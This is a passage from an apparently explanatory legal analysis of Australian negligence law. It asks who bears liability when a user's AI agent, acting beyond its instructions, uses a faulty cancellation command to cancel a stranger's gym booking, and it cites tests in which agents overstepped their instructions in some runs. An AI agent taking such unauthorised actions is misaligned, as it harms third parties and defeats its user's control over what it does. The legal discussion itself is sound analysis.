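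The patient would find it hardest to prove that the cancellation caused the injury. In *Tabet v Gett* (2010), the High Court refused to compensate a young girl with a tumour for losing a chance of a better outcome when doctors delayed her brain scan. Patients can recover full damages if they show that the delay more likely than not caused the harm. Otherwise they get nothing, even if they lost a 40 per cent chance of avoiding it.

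This rule makes a claim for a lost waitlist place much weaker than a claim for a lost confirmed appointment. Suppose prompt treatment would have prevented the injury in 55 per cent of similar cases. A patient who lost a confirmed appointment could satisfy the rule. A patient at the top of the waitlist, with an 88 per cent chance of getting an appointment, had only a 48 per cent chance of avoiding the injury (0.88 × 0.55). A court might instead treat the appointment and the treatment as separate questions and find each more likely than not, but the defendant would certainly argue that the two chances should be multiplied.

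A cancelled medical appointment changes the legal position a great deal only if the patient's health suffers. If the patient got another appointment the next week and suffered no injury, the claim would be limited to financial losses such as missed wages or the fee for a private consultation. Worry alone would not be enough, since Victorian law generally requires a recognised psychiatric illness before it compensates mental harm in negligence.

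### Whether publicity makes the next case easier to foresee

Australian courts do not require a defendant to have foreseen the exact course of events. In *Chapman v Hearse* (1961), a passing car killed a doctor who had stopped to help the victim of a road accident. The High Court held the driver who had caused the first accident partly responsible, because some injury to a rescuer was foreseeable even if the details were not. Likewise, a user would need only to have foreseen that an agent might interfere with other people's bookings, not that it would find a faulty cancellation command.

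A court would have to judge Bird by what a reasonable person in his position would have known when he booked, so the August publicity cannot count against him.

The case could count against the next user whose agent cancels a stranger's booking. It was reported around the world, and ASD addressed its notice about the case to individuals and families as well as businesses, so that user would find it harder to call the result unimaginable. Tests by Zhang and colleagues, in which agents overstepped their instructions in 19.2 per cent of runs, further weaken that defence.

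The publicity probably matters more for companies than for users. A reasonable provider of booking software follows security news and can afford to test its cancellation commands, and ASD warned operators of online services directly. Many ordinary users have never heard of the case, and a court might not expect them to have. Most also cannot tell whether a particular website has the same flaw. The past behavior of a user's own agent is better evidence of what that user should have foreseen than a news story about someone else's agent.

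The displaced member's main problem is that a court could decide that negligence law does not compensate the loss of a waitlist place, even if the user foresaw that somebody might lose one.

### Australia's planned AI standards

In mid-2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a plan to legislate AI standards by early 2027. Harvey and Youssef report in *'Never bring a knife to a gunfight'* that the plan should cover education and training, workplace rights and productivity, and faster approvals for data centres. They don't list liability for AI agents, but they wrote shortly before the gym case became public, and the government could still add it.

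From 10 December 2026, a separate change to the Privacy Act will require businesses to explain in their privacy policies when a computer program uses personal information to make decisions that could significantly affect someone's rights or interests. A decision about a gym waitlist is unlikely to meet that threshold, and the new rule requires disclosure without making anyone liable for what an agent does.
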